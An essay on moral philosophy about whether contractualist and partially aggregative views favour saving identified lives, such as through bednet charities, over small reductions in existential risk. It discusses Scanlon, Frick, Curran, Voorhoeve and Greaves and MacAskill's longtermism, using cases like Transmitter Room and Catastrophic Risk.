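# Contractualist and anti-aggregative objections to putting existential risk ahead of saving lives

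## Contractualism, aggregation and risk: the ideas needed

Money can save lives directly, by paying for protection or treatment that reaches a few people who would otherwise die, or it can pay for work that slightly lowers everyone's risk of dying in a global catastrophe. The standard examples are the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that funds insecticide-treated bednets, and work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

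Suppose a sum of money could either save ten people from certain death or cut every living person's risk of death by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the cut in risk would save about 8,000 lives in expectation (the number of people multiplied by the reduction in each person's probability of dying). Someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation would fund the cut in risk. Some philosophers think the ten have the stronger claim, because each of them will certainly die without help, while everyone else would gain only a one-in-a-million reduction in their risk of death.

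That thought comes chiefly from contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates the theory's appeal with an example. A donor has moved money from AMF to existential risk, and must justify that decision to a desperately poor parent whose child may die as a result. Fischer and his co-author allow that a good answer may exist, but doubt that it would be easy to give.

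### What a person could reasonably reject

For Scanlon, an act is wrong if anyone it affects could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. These principles are general rules for how people may behave, and the aim is a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement" (Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). The test is whether people have reason to reject a principle, even if they never actually object to it.

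The word "reasonably" matters because almost any principle burdens somebody, so a burden alone cannot be enough to reject one. If a principle burdens one person, but every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else, the first person cannot reasonably reject it.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran sets out two restrictions on the objections that people may bring to a principle. Under the personal-reasons restriction, they may object only to what the principle would do to them. They may not object that it would leave less happiness in the world, since that is not about anyone in particular. Under the individualist restriction, objections are compared in pairs, one person's against another's. A person's claim (Curran and some others write "complaint") is their own reason for wanting one option chosen, and it is as strong as what they stand to gain or lose.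 Because claims are compared in pairs, five people with modest claims cannot pool them into one large claim.

Scanlon's best-known case for these rules is Transmitter Room. Jones, a technician at a television station, has had an accident with the equipment broadcasting a World Cup match and is suffering very painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to switch the equipment off, which would interrupt the match for some minutes for millions of viewers. If the audience is large enough, the viewers' total annoyance will exceed Jones's pain. Scanlon holds that Jones must get help at once, however many people are watching. Jones's claim is clearly stronger than any single viewer's, because missing part of a match is nowhere near as bad as the pain of the shocks.

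The verdict rests on an idea that John Rawls made famous as the separateness of persons. An individual can sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of many later comforts, because the same individual gets the comforts, but Jones gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) illustrates the point by comparing many headaches with one death. If a multitude of people each have a headache, the total pain is great, but nobody experiences that total or suffers anything worse than a headache, whereas the person who dies loses everything.

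This is a good reason for a moral theory to give some role to comparisons between individuals, but not obviously a reason to let them settle everything. Contractualists ran into trouble by assuming that they did.

### Why save two rather than one

Comparing claims in pairs runs into trouble in a case that goes back to John Taurek. Five swimmers are on one rock and a single swimmer is on another. The tide is rising, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each of the six has the same claim to go on living. None of the five can strengthen her claim by citing the other four deaths, because those deaths do not happen to her. The comparison therefore gives a tie, and the fairest principle seems to be to toss a coin, which gives each swimmer an even chance. Most people find this very hard to accept, because they think the lifeguard should save the five.

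Scanlon replied in 1998 with the tiebreak argument. When there is one swimmer on each rock, their claims balance. If a second swimmer joins one of them and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, or rescues the lone swimmer, the lifeguard acts as if the newcomer were not there. The newcomer can reasonably reject a principle that allows this. So the lifeguard must save the two, and Scanlon thought the argument showed this without adding any claims together.

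Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer has no additional personal reason to offer. Both swimmers on the fuller rock want to live, and the lone swimmer has an equally strong reason. The newcomer's complaint that "My presence is making no difference" is a criticism of the theory's method rather than a further burden on the newcomer.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, accepts the objection and calls the strict one-against-one reading of reasonable rejection a mistake. The theory was supposed to take everyone's reasons into account, and a principle that ignores all but the strongest reason on each side does not do so. In the repaired argument, the lone swimmer asks whether it is reasonable to reject a principle of saving the two. One of the two opposing reasons counterbalances the lone swimmer's own, and the other makes the rejection unreasonable. Scanlon compares this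 to the way reasons add up for a single agent. A father may have good enough reason to stay late at work if only his wife wants him home, but not if his daughter does too.

Scanlon keeps the rule that only personal reasons count, which makes the new version asymmetrical. Other people's reasons can add up to a decisive case against rejecting a principle, but a group still cannot combine its members' reasons into a ground for rejecting one. In his new explanation of Transmitter Room, the viewers lose because their few minutes of enjoyment are not relevant to a decision about someone in great pain, not because adding up reasons is always ruled out. If the television company has promised them an uninterrupted match, Jones's agony cancels the promise. Scanlon admits he has no general account of relevance and calls it "broadly speaking a moral question".

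So an argument that cites Scanlon as an authority for a flat ban on aggregation relies on his 1998 book. On the 2025 version, the choice between the ten and the eight billion would depend on whether a very small cut in one person's risk is relevant when someone else faces certain death, and Scanlon gives no formula for deciding that.

### Full, no and partial aggregation

Aggregation means adding up the claims of different people so that many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. Full aggregation always allows this, so enough headaches will outweigh a death. A view with no aggregation never allows it, which protects Jones but, as Francis points out, also means sparing one person two broken legs rather than sparing a million people one broken leg each.

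Partial aggregation lies between full aggregation and none. It allows claims to be added up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. A view is anti-aggregative if it forbids at least some adding up, so both partial aggregation and no aggregation count.

The most popular version of partial aggregation comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, under the name Aggregate Relevant Claims. The procedure has four steps:

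1. Give each person whose wellbeing is at stake a claim, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose. (Voorhoeve also gives extra strength to the claims of people who are worse off to begin with.)
2. Treat claims as competing when no option satisfies them together.
3. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it. If it is strong enough by comparison it is relevant; if not, discard it.
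4. Add up the relevant claims on each side and choose the option that satisfies the greater total.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the procedure. Suppose a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against paraplegia 40 and a claim against a mild headache 0.001, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. If the choice is between saving one person's life and preventing three cases of paraplegia, each paraplegia claim is above the threshold of 10 and together they sum to 120, so the three people get the help. If the choice is between saving that life and preventing 200,000 headaches, the headache claims would sum to 200, twice the strength of the claim against death. But each is far below 10, so step 3 removes them all before any adding begins, and the one person is saved. Full aggregation would favour preventing the headaches in this second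 case, while a view that allows no aggregation would save the one life in both cases.

The weak point of this view is its threshold, since it is unclear why it should be a tenth. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) replaces the ratio with a test of what people may do on their own behalf, on which a claim is relevant if its owner could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone who is about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if he could have used them to save a stranger's life. Saving the stranger would be admirable but not morally required. Someone who is about to get a headache may not put preventing it ahead of the stranger's life.

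In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar takes up this link with duties of rescue and concludes that partial aggregation no longer needs to rest on contractualism. If a person would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, they cannot ask a third party to prevent the headache and let the stranger die. The same holds for everyone else with a headache, so there are no claims to add up. A reader who finds Scanlon's theory unconvincing can therefore still believe that no number of trivial claims can outweigh a life.

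Many people seem to judge this way. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9% thought that some number of paraplegias, but no number of headaches, should take priority over a young adult's life. Another 31.2% would save the life in either case, and only 4.1% gave the answers that full aggregation requires. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably over-represents people interested in the subject.

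One drawback of the view is that the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available, even one that nobody intends to choose, because relevance depends on the strongest competing claim. In a doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) develops the view, calling it the Relevance View, and defends it against the main objections.

### Claims when nobody knows who will be harmed

In all these cases everybody knows who will suffer what, unlike in work on catastrophes and most public health. A theory based on claims must therefore specify how strong a claim someone has against a harm that will probably never happen.

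Curran brings out the two main answers with a case called Side Effects. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. If they go untreated exactly one of them will die, and nobody can find out in advance which one. A pill would remove the danger completely, but it gives everyone who takes it nausea. The nausea is a worse prospect for each person than the tiny risk of the disease, though far less bad than actually having the disease. (Curran's chapter prints the individual risk as 0.001%. One death among a million people is a risk of 0.0001% each.)

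The ex ante view measures each person's claim by how much an act changes that person's prospects, judged before the outcome is known. Each of the million people expects to be worse off with the pill, so there are a million claims against handing it out and none in favour, and the view rules it out. When the view is applied to catastrophes, a person whose risk would fall by a tiny amount has only a tiny claim. The contractualist case against putting existential risk first starts from this point.

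The ex post view is instead based on the claims of those who would be harmed in each possible outcome. Without the pill, someone is certain to die, and it doesn't matter that this person can't yet be identified. When claims are compared one by one, that person's claim against death is stronger than any of the million claims against nausea, so everyone should get the pill.

Suppose a death is a loss of 1,000,000 units and a bout of nausea is a loss of 2. Before the outcome is known, the disease gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is an expected loss of 1 unit, and the pill gives each person a loss of 2, so the ex ante view opposes the pill. Ex post, the strongest claim for the pill is 1,000,000 and the strongest against it is 2, so the ex post view favours it. Full aggregation agrees with the ex ante view here, because the nausea comes to 2,000,000 units in total and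 the death to only 1,000,000.

Side Effects is a simple case because the number of deaths is fixed. Curran also considers a version in which each person runs an independent one-in-a-million risk. On average one person still dies, but there could be no deaths or several, and any of the million might be among the dead. On an ex post view, we must then recognise a million possible claims against death and discount them for their improbability. How the risks are connected can therefore make a large difference on an ex post view, even when each person's own risk stays the same.

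According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but most contractualists, including Scanlon, have since adopted the ex ante view or some mixture of the two. One reason is that a strict ex post view seems to rule out ordinary driving. In a large city, driving is practically certain to kill some blameless pedestrian, whose claim after the fact is stronger than anyone's interest in getting to the shops. Judged in advance, a very small risk of death may be worth accepting for the benefits that driving brings to nearly everyone, including the pedestrian.

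But the ex ante view faces an awkward case too, devised by Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with one unexploded mine, which only Z can disarm. Z will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If Z refuses, one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker's risk is 1%, so each has an ex ante claim worth a tenth of a case of pneumonia, while Z's claim is worth a whole case. Z's claim is the strongest when the claims are compared one by one, so the ex ante view allows Z to leave the mine armed.

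## The case for putting existential risk first

Cases like the mine and the pill pose no special puzzle for someone who multiplies each person's possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results. They get the same total whether they start from each person's prospects or from each possible outcome. Even a tiny cut in extinction risk can then be worth a great deal, because so many people could gain from it, including people not yet born.

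The best-known argument of this kind supports longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is often the best use of resources, or a required one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do the most for the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, but the cost figures below date from 2021.

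### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill take bednets as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term. Bednets save a life for about $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. More speculative projects might do better, but the argument would hold even if they did much better.

They then estimate how many people are still to come. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system (10²⁷ lives) and no chance of anything larger. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable figure is at least that high, since even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way would add 10³² lives to the expected total. They include the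 smaller estimates so that the argument does not depend entirely on remote chances of a gigantic future.

The size of the future supports the argument only if present actions can have lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions persist once the world has entered them. Examples are extinction and permanent control of the world by an artificial superintelligence, or by a dictator who used one to take power. Work that changes the odds of ending up in such a condition therefore has lasting effects.

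Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, well below the 5% median in the surveys they cite. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent such a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

- $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1% × 1%, which is one in 100,000.
- $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it cuts the risk by one in a trillion.
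- One in a trillion of 10¹⁴ future lives is 100 lives.

On the restricted estimate, then, $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as bednets. The same method gives these results for all three risks:

| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
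| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figure assumes that there is a one-in-150-million chance of an asteroid at least 10 km wide hitting the Earth in the next century, and that finding any still undetected would cost up to $1.2 billion. The pandemic figure assumes a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction, which spending $250 billion would reduce by 1%.

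Only AI beats bednets in every column, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and the 1% is their own estimate. It also dates from a time when few people worked on the problem and the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Still, AI's margin over bednets is wide. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of assumptions that would put AI work below bednets: the restricted estimate, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion preventing only 0.001% of catastrophes. Together these give 0.001 lives per $100. They find that combination unreasonable but admit that this judgment is contentious.

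Almost all the lives in these totals are future lives, but Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad doubts that the future is worth so much in expectation, because if existential risk stays high century after century, surviving this century mostly delays catastrophe.

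Some readers will also distrust any argument that relies on small probabilities of enormous gains. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the more likely ways their own argument could fail. They reply that spending $1 billion would reduce AI risk by one in 100,000, which is not an especially small probability. People wear helmets to cycle 35 miles, even though the risk of dying is about one in a million.

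### From what is best to what one ought to do

Even if reducing existential risk is the best use of money, it does not follow that anyone must choose it. Many moral theories let people do less than the best, or forbid some ways of bringing it about. Greaves and MacAskill try to win over people who hold such theories with the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the agent would give up comparatively little, the agent ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
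2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

If the options close to the best are those that do the most for the far future, people ought to choose them. The argument fits a donor well because giving to one charity rather than another breaks no prohibition, and the gift costs the donor the same either way.

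It is hard to deny that the stakes matter to some degree. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and most people take that as a reason to doubt his view. In wartime, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and time with their families. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the stakes-sensitivity principle is extremely modest because moderate non-consequentialists already let high stakes override serious prohibitions. In *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen rejects a broader principle, from an earlier version of the paper, that high stakes tend to make prohibitions and personal freedoms insignificant.

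The principle is a problem for an anti-aggregative view because Greaves and MacAskill use "stakes" to mean the total amount of good at stake, and that total can be huge even if nobody stands to gain much. In Transmitter Room, the viewers' combined enjoyment can be as large as one likes, helping them breaks no obvious prohibition, and the technician in charge gives up nothing. The principle then seems to favour leaving Jones in agony, so anyone who agrees with Scanlon that Jones should be rescued has already rejected the principle in this form.

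Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits rules out too much. Their examples are a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or cut their carbon emissions. Each of these acts makes only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet in at least some of these cases the person clearly ought to act. They think the natural explanation is that so much is at stake in total.

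These examples are weaker than they look. Voting takes about an hour, and partial aggregation may well allow many small claims to outweigh that. The soldier is harder to explain because he risks his life, but a contractualist could say that refusing to do so would unfairly leave others to face the danger for him. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that this difference may matter. Their opponents rely on this difference, so the reply leaves the central disagreement open. To settle it, Greaves and MacAskill would need an argument that small claims can add up to outweigh a life.

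### Headaches, deaths and small risks

One such argument starts from the separateness of persons, which Rawls and his followers used against aggregation, the adding up of different people's claims. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that it supports aggregation, because separate people have independent value. On this view, torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, and denying this fails to give each victim full weight. This is an objection to a total ban on aggregation, but partial aggregation also adds up claims of equal strength, so it can be compatible with this judgment about the five victims.

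Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, has an argument that threatens partial aggregation too. It concludes that enough headaches can be worse than a death, and it uses premises that most people accept:

1. *Risk.* It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. *Many headaches.* It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.
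3. *Transitivity.* If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
4. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.

*Risk* is plausible because five million such risks amount to five deaths in expectation. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%. *Many headaches* is plausible because people take small risks of death for small benefits all the time, for instance when they drive to the shops for aspirin.

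Someone who takes the ex ante view can reject *Risk*. Each of the five million has a claim about a millionth as strong as that of the person who would certainly die, so it is better to let the five million run the risk than to let that person die. The same judgement leads contractualists to put bednets ahead of existential risk. Norcross's argument shows how unusual this judgement is, but it has little force against someone who has already made it.

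Someone who holds the ex post view would reject the premise *Many headaches*, because some of the five million will almost certainly die and their claims are far stronger than any claim against a headache. A drawback of this view is that it makes many ordinary risks hard to justify.

Partial aggregation also gives a reason to doubt *Transitivity*. In an example from Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024), one person will die, 1,000 people will each lose an arm and a million people will each lose a finger. Partial aggregation can favour saving the arms over the life, the fingers over the arms, and the life over the fingers, so the preferences form a cycle. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is acceptable or a sufficient reason to reject partial aggregation, and Norcross's argument does not resolve the dispute.

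### Many small risks in a row

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, attacks partial aggregation without assuming that "better than" is transitive. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out the reasoning step by step. In Wu's example, you must walk down a long corridor past N buttons, where N is an enormous number. Pressing a button cures a stranger's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end, somebody draws a ticket at random, and the person holding it, if there is one, dies.

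1. You may cure one headache even if there is a one-in-N chance that someone else will die as a result.
2. You may not cure N headaches if someone else will certainly die as a result.
3. Pressing any one button is just like curing the single headache, so you may press each button.
4. If you may press each button, you may press them all.
5. Pressing them all has the same outcome as curing N headaches at the cost of a certain death. So if you may do the one, you may do the other.
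6. So you may cure N headaches even if someone else will certainly die as a result, which contradicts step 2.

Horton also gives versions in which you are required, not just permitted, to cure the headaches. In all of them, a partial aggregationist seems committed to the judgements about the single headache and the N headaches, so the problem must be in the steps that connect them. Lazar faces a similar difficulty, because it seems permissible to keep taking small risks to prevent headaches, even when one knows that some of those risks will eventually kill someone.

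Wu thinks the joining steps are the problem, and shows that they cause trouble even when no risk is involved. Suppose that partial aggregation favours saving 40 arms over two lives, 1,600 fingers over 80 arms, and one life over 3,200 fingers. A rescuer who faces these choices on three different days, and decides each separately, saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, considers a related reversal, in which groups that lose separately win when combined, and denies that such problems are fatal.

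Wu argues that the joining steps behind this terrible-looking result fail in cases that have nothing to do with aggregation. Someone may like tea and coffee in such different ways that an extra dollar would not decide between them. On Monday she may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave her with one tea and one coffee when she could have had both drinks and two dollars. In a single decision, she would never choose the two drinks alone over the same drinks plus two dollars.

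Wu argues that the joining steps mix two ways of thinking about choices over time. A partial aggregationist can consistently judge each choice by its own effects or judge the whole series by its outcome, but not both. If you judge each choice separately, you may press every button, even though it would be wrong to cure all the headaches at once for the same sacrifice. If you judge the series, a press that would be fine on its own may be wrong because of the presses to come.

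Horton finds both ways of judging the rescuer's choices absurd. Suppose she could also save everyone in the larger group at once on Monday. If she judges each choice alone, she should do that when she can, but otherwise make three choices that save half as many people. If she judges the series as a whole, what she should do on Monday may depend on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection assumes the rival way of judging. This is a fair defence against the charge of contradiction, but partial aggregationists must still accept one of these two results, while full aggregation avoids both.

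Kowalczyk's own puzzle involves a single choice. The people facing death are on island A, those facing lost arms are on B, and those facing lost fingers are on C. A captain has enough medicine for one island. Because of fog, the captain knows only that one island is close, that another can be reached after a stressful delay, and that three arrangements are equally likely: A close and B farther off, B close and C farther off, or C close and A farther off. Partial aggregation favours the farther island in every arrangement. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever the captain chooses, and would rather be rescued without the delay, so everyone has better prospects if the captain heads for the closer island. Partial aggregation therefore favours the closer island if claims are measured ex ante, and the farther one if they are measured ex post.

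## The argument from each person's prospects

Kowalczyk's captain could take a course that gives every islander better prospects, and it seems perverse to take the other one. The philosopher Johann Frick built the best-known version of the ex ante view on a similar thought, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Frick's main example is a mass vaccination, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes in detail before criticising the view. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities give them all one of three vaccines:

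- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus still paralyses one of each child's legs for life.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. In the other 0.1% of cases it does nothing and the child dies. The risks are independent.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed. It does nothing for the other 1,000, and everyone knows in advance who they are.

Frick asks which vaccine someone would choose for a single child, Ann, if they cared only about her. Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 is better for her because its expected value is 9.99, while Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. The same calculation applies to each of the other 999,999 children, so Vaccine 2 is in every child's interest beforehand, even though about 1,000 of them will die. The authorities can later tell any of the children, including the unlucky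 ones, that they did what was in that child's own best interest when they had to choose.

An ex post view rules out Vaccine 2, because someone will almost certainly die and a claim against death is stronger than any claim against a paralysed leg. It also cannot easily explain why Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 3, since about 1,000 children die either way. The ex ante view can explain this, because Vaccine 3 leaves 1,000 particular children with no chance of survival, and each has a very strong claim against it. According to Rüger, Scanlon credits an early version of Frick's article with changing his view on risk.

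### When the options favour different people

The argument so far covers only cases in which one option is best for everybody. A donor who must choose between funding bednets and reducing existential risk has no such option. Frick extends the view to conflicts of this kind with a case called Miners. A mining accident has trapped Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives in expectation.

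Frick compares Jones with one other miner at a time. If the choice were between saving Jones from certain death and cutting another miner Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, everyone would save Jones. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, and they cannot combine their claims, so the money should go to saving Jones.

The contractualist case against putting existential risk first has the same structure as Miners. The vaccination case supports it less than it might seem to, because someone who adds up expected benefits will also choose Vaccine 2 but, in Miners, will make the mine safer. One can agree that a policy is justified when it improves everyone's prospects without agreeing that the person with the most to gain should have priority when prospects conflict.

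Rüger thinks that even the vaccination argument fails, and gives a case in which 26 hostages are held in separate glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but disfigure the occupants. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism favours saving her, since she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore favours letting the person in the weak box die.

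Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference. The verdict also depends on how many people would suffer disfigurement, and it would reverse with fewer than 20 others. To Rüger this looks like trading one life against many minor harms, which contractualists wanted to avoid. A defender of the ex ante view can point out that all 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the weak box, since it gives each of them the best prospects. The case is still uncomfortable for anyone who was drawn to contractualism because it protects people like Jones in Transmitter Room.

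### Ten patients and 100 million people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the ex ante view to a case called Catastrophic Risk, in which a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and Arthur's donation to the research would cut that risk to one in two million.

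The research lowers the expected number of deaths from 100 (100 million × one in a million) to 50. It therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

For each of the 100 million people, the research lowers the risk of death from ten in ten million to five in ten million, a reduction of one in two million. On the ex ante view, each person has a claim only to that reduction. Treatment turns a patient's near-certain death into near-certain survival, so each patient's claim is about two million times as strong.

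If Arthur may never add up people's claims, he must treat the patients, however large the country's population. If ten billion people faced the same risk, the research would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but no individual's claim would be stronger.

Curran concludes that funding the research would be wrong, which is a stronger claim than that Arthur need not fund it. An earlier version of the argument, in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022), makes treating the patients obligatory if Arthur is going to fund either project, but he may be free to keep his money.

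The people in the case are alive now, but Curran uses them as a model for people in the far future. Nobody can shape the far future with much certainty, so trying to improve it usually helps any one future person's prospects only slightly. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have claims just as living people do. Their claims are weak because present actions do so little for each of them, not because they do not yet exist.

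One might object that real catastrophes could be much more likely than one in a million. Curran replies that the size of the reduction matters, not the starting level. Cutting a risk from 20% to 19.99995% also gives each person a claim to a risk reduction of five in ten million. That is correct, but the starting level limits how large the reduction can be. A one-in-a-million risk can fall by at most one in a million, while a 20% risk can fall by much more.

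Curran allows two exceptions. Some actions, such as leaving money in trust, have fairly predictable effects on the distant future. And if future people are likely to be badly off, their claims might be stronger under a theory that gives extra weight to the worse off.

### Are such small claims relevant?

If the 100 million claims were relevant, they would add up to the equivalent of 50 lives, so partial aggregationists need a further reason to treat the ten patients.

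Some claims to a reduction in risk are surely relevant. In a case that Curran adapts from Norman Daniels, Bernard will almost certainly die of a disease unless he gets five doses of a medicine. The same doses could instead protect five other people. Without them, exactly one of the five will develop the disease, but nobody knows which. Each of the five has a one-in-five risk, so Bernard's claim is five times as strong as any of theirs. If claims could never be added up, Bernard would get the medicine. But on the made-up threshold of one tenth used earlier, the five claims are relevant, and together they equal his.

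A claim to a one-in-two-million improvement in prospects is far below any such threshold, but the threshold itself needs to be justified. Curran first considers the usual reasons for distrusting aggregation. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million tiny improvements in prospects, just as nobody suffers the sum of many headaches. It also seems disrespectful to weigh such a tiny risk to one person against another person's almost certain death. These reasons are strongest if we already accept that only prospects matter. Unlike the headaches, a catastrophe would kill people, and Curran addresses that difference separately when judging the case by outcomes.

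The more important argument builds on Voorhoeve's idea that a claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the competing one. Curran turns this into the sacrifice test, under which a claim against one harm is relevant to a claim against a greater harm only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm even though suffering it would spare someone else the greater one.

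Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet on the other side of a road. Nobody else can help, and the child will probably die. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so if Harry crosses there is a very small chance that a car will hit and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. The argument then runs as follows:

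1. A claim against a tiny risk of death is relevant to a claim against a large risk of death only if someone may refuse to run the tiny risk to save another person from the large one.
2. Harry may not refuse.
3. So a claim against a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a claim against a large one.
4. Each of the 100 million has only a claim against a tiny risk, while each patient has a claim against near-certain death.
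5. So Arthur should discard the 100 million claims before adding anything up.

Greaves and MacAskill say that cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. By that figure, a risk of five in ten million is the risk of cycling about 17 miles. It would be hard to excuse someone who let a stranger die to avoid a bicycle ride that long. So the test gives a fairly clear answer for Catastrophic Risk, but is less helpful with larger risks. Curran does not say how dangerous the road would have to be for Harry to be allowed to stay where he is.

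Some people told Curran that their intuitions might differ in a more abstract case, in which the rescuer must enter a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran is not sure about those intuitions and would give more weight to everyday cases. But if the odds are the same, the road crossing and the lottery are the same gamble for Harry. Anyone who judges them differently has some reason to suspect that Risky Rescue is persuasive partly because crossing roads is familiar.

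### From certain harms to small probabilities

Fischer and his co-author reach a similar verdict in the Rethink Priorities essay, but they write about real charities. Their argument has three steps:

1. If each harm is certain to happen without help and certain not to happen with it, contractualism favours preventing a few grave harms over preventing far more numerous tiny ones.
2. The same holds for probabilities. Large cuts in a few people's risk of a grave harm take priority over tiny cuts in far more people's risk of a similar harm.
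3. Giving to the global poor makes comparatively large cuts in some people's risk of death, while work on existential risk makes tiny cuts in many more people's.

They conclude that if a donor ought to give to either the poor or existential risk reduction, the donor should give to the poor, other things being equal. They include the "if" because they think it debatable whether contractualism requires people to give to charity at all.

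Transmitter Room supports step 1. Rescuing Jones deprives the viewers of the match, and causing a small loss is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent one. If Jones should be rescued anyway, the case for saving a person in grave danger should be even stronger when others would only miss a small benefit. Step 1 is also compatible with partial aggregation.

Step 2 assumes the ex ante view, which the essay supports with Frick's vaccination argument. In a case called Different Probabilities, Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the next hour, and 200 other people each have a probability of 0.01. You can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 prevents two deaths in expectation, four times as many as helping Amy. But her claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs, and Fischer and his co-author think it probably outweighs them all, much as Jones's claim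 outweighs the viewers'. They allow that the person at greatest risk may not always take priority. If 1,000 people each had a 0.49 probability of death, it could be right to help them rather than Amy.

The comparison with Transmitter Room is strained here, because missing ten minutes of football is trivial, while a 1% chance of dying in the next hour would terrify most people. Curran's sacrifice test may even support the opposite conclusion, since it is far from obvious that someone must accept a 1% risk of death to rescue a stranger who has an even chance of surviving anyway. If they may refuse, the test gives no reason to discard the 200 claims, which would add up to four times Amy's. A partial aggregationist could therefore reject the verdict in Different Probabilities and still accept the one in Catastrophic Risk, where the risks are tens of thousands of times smaller.

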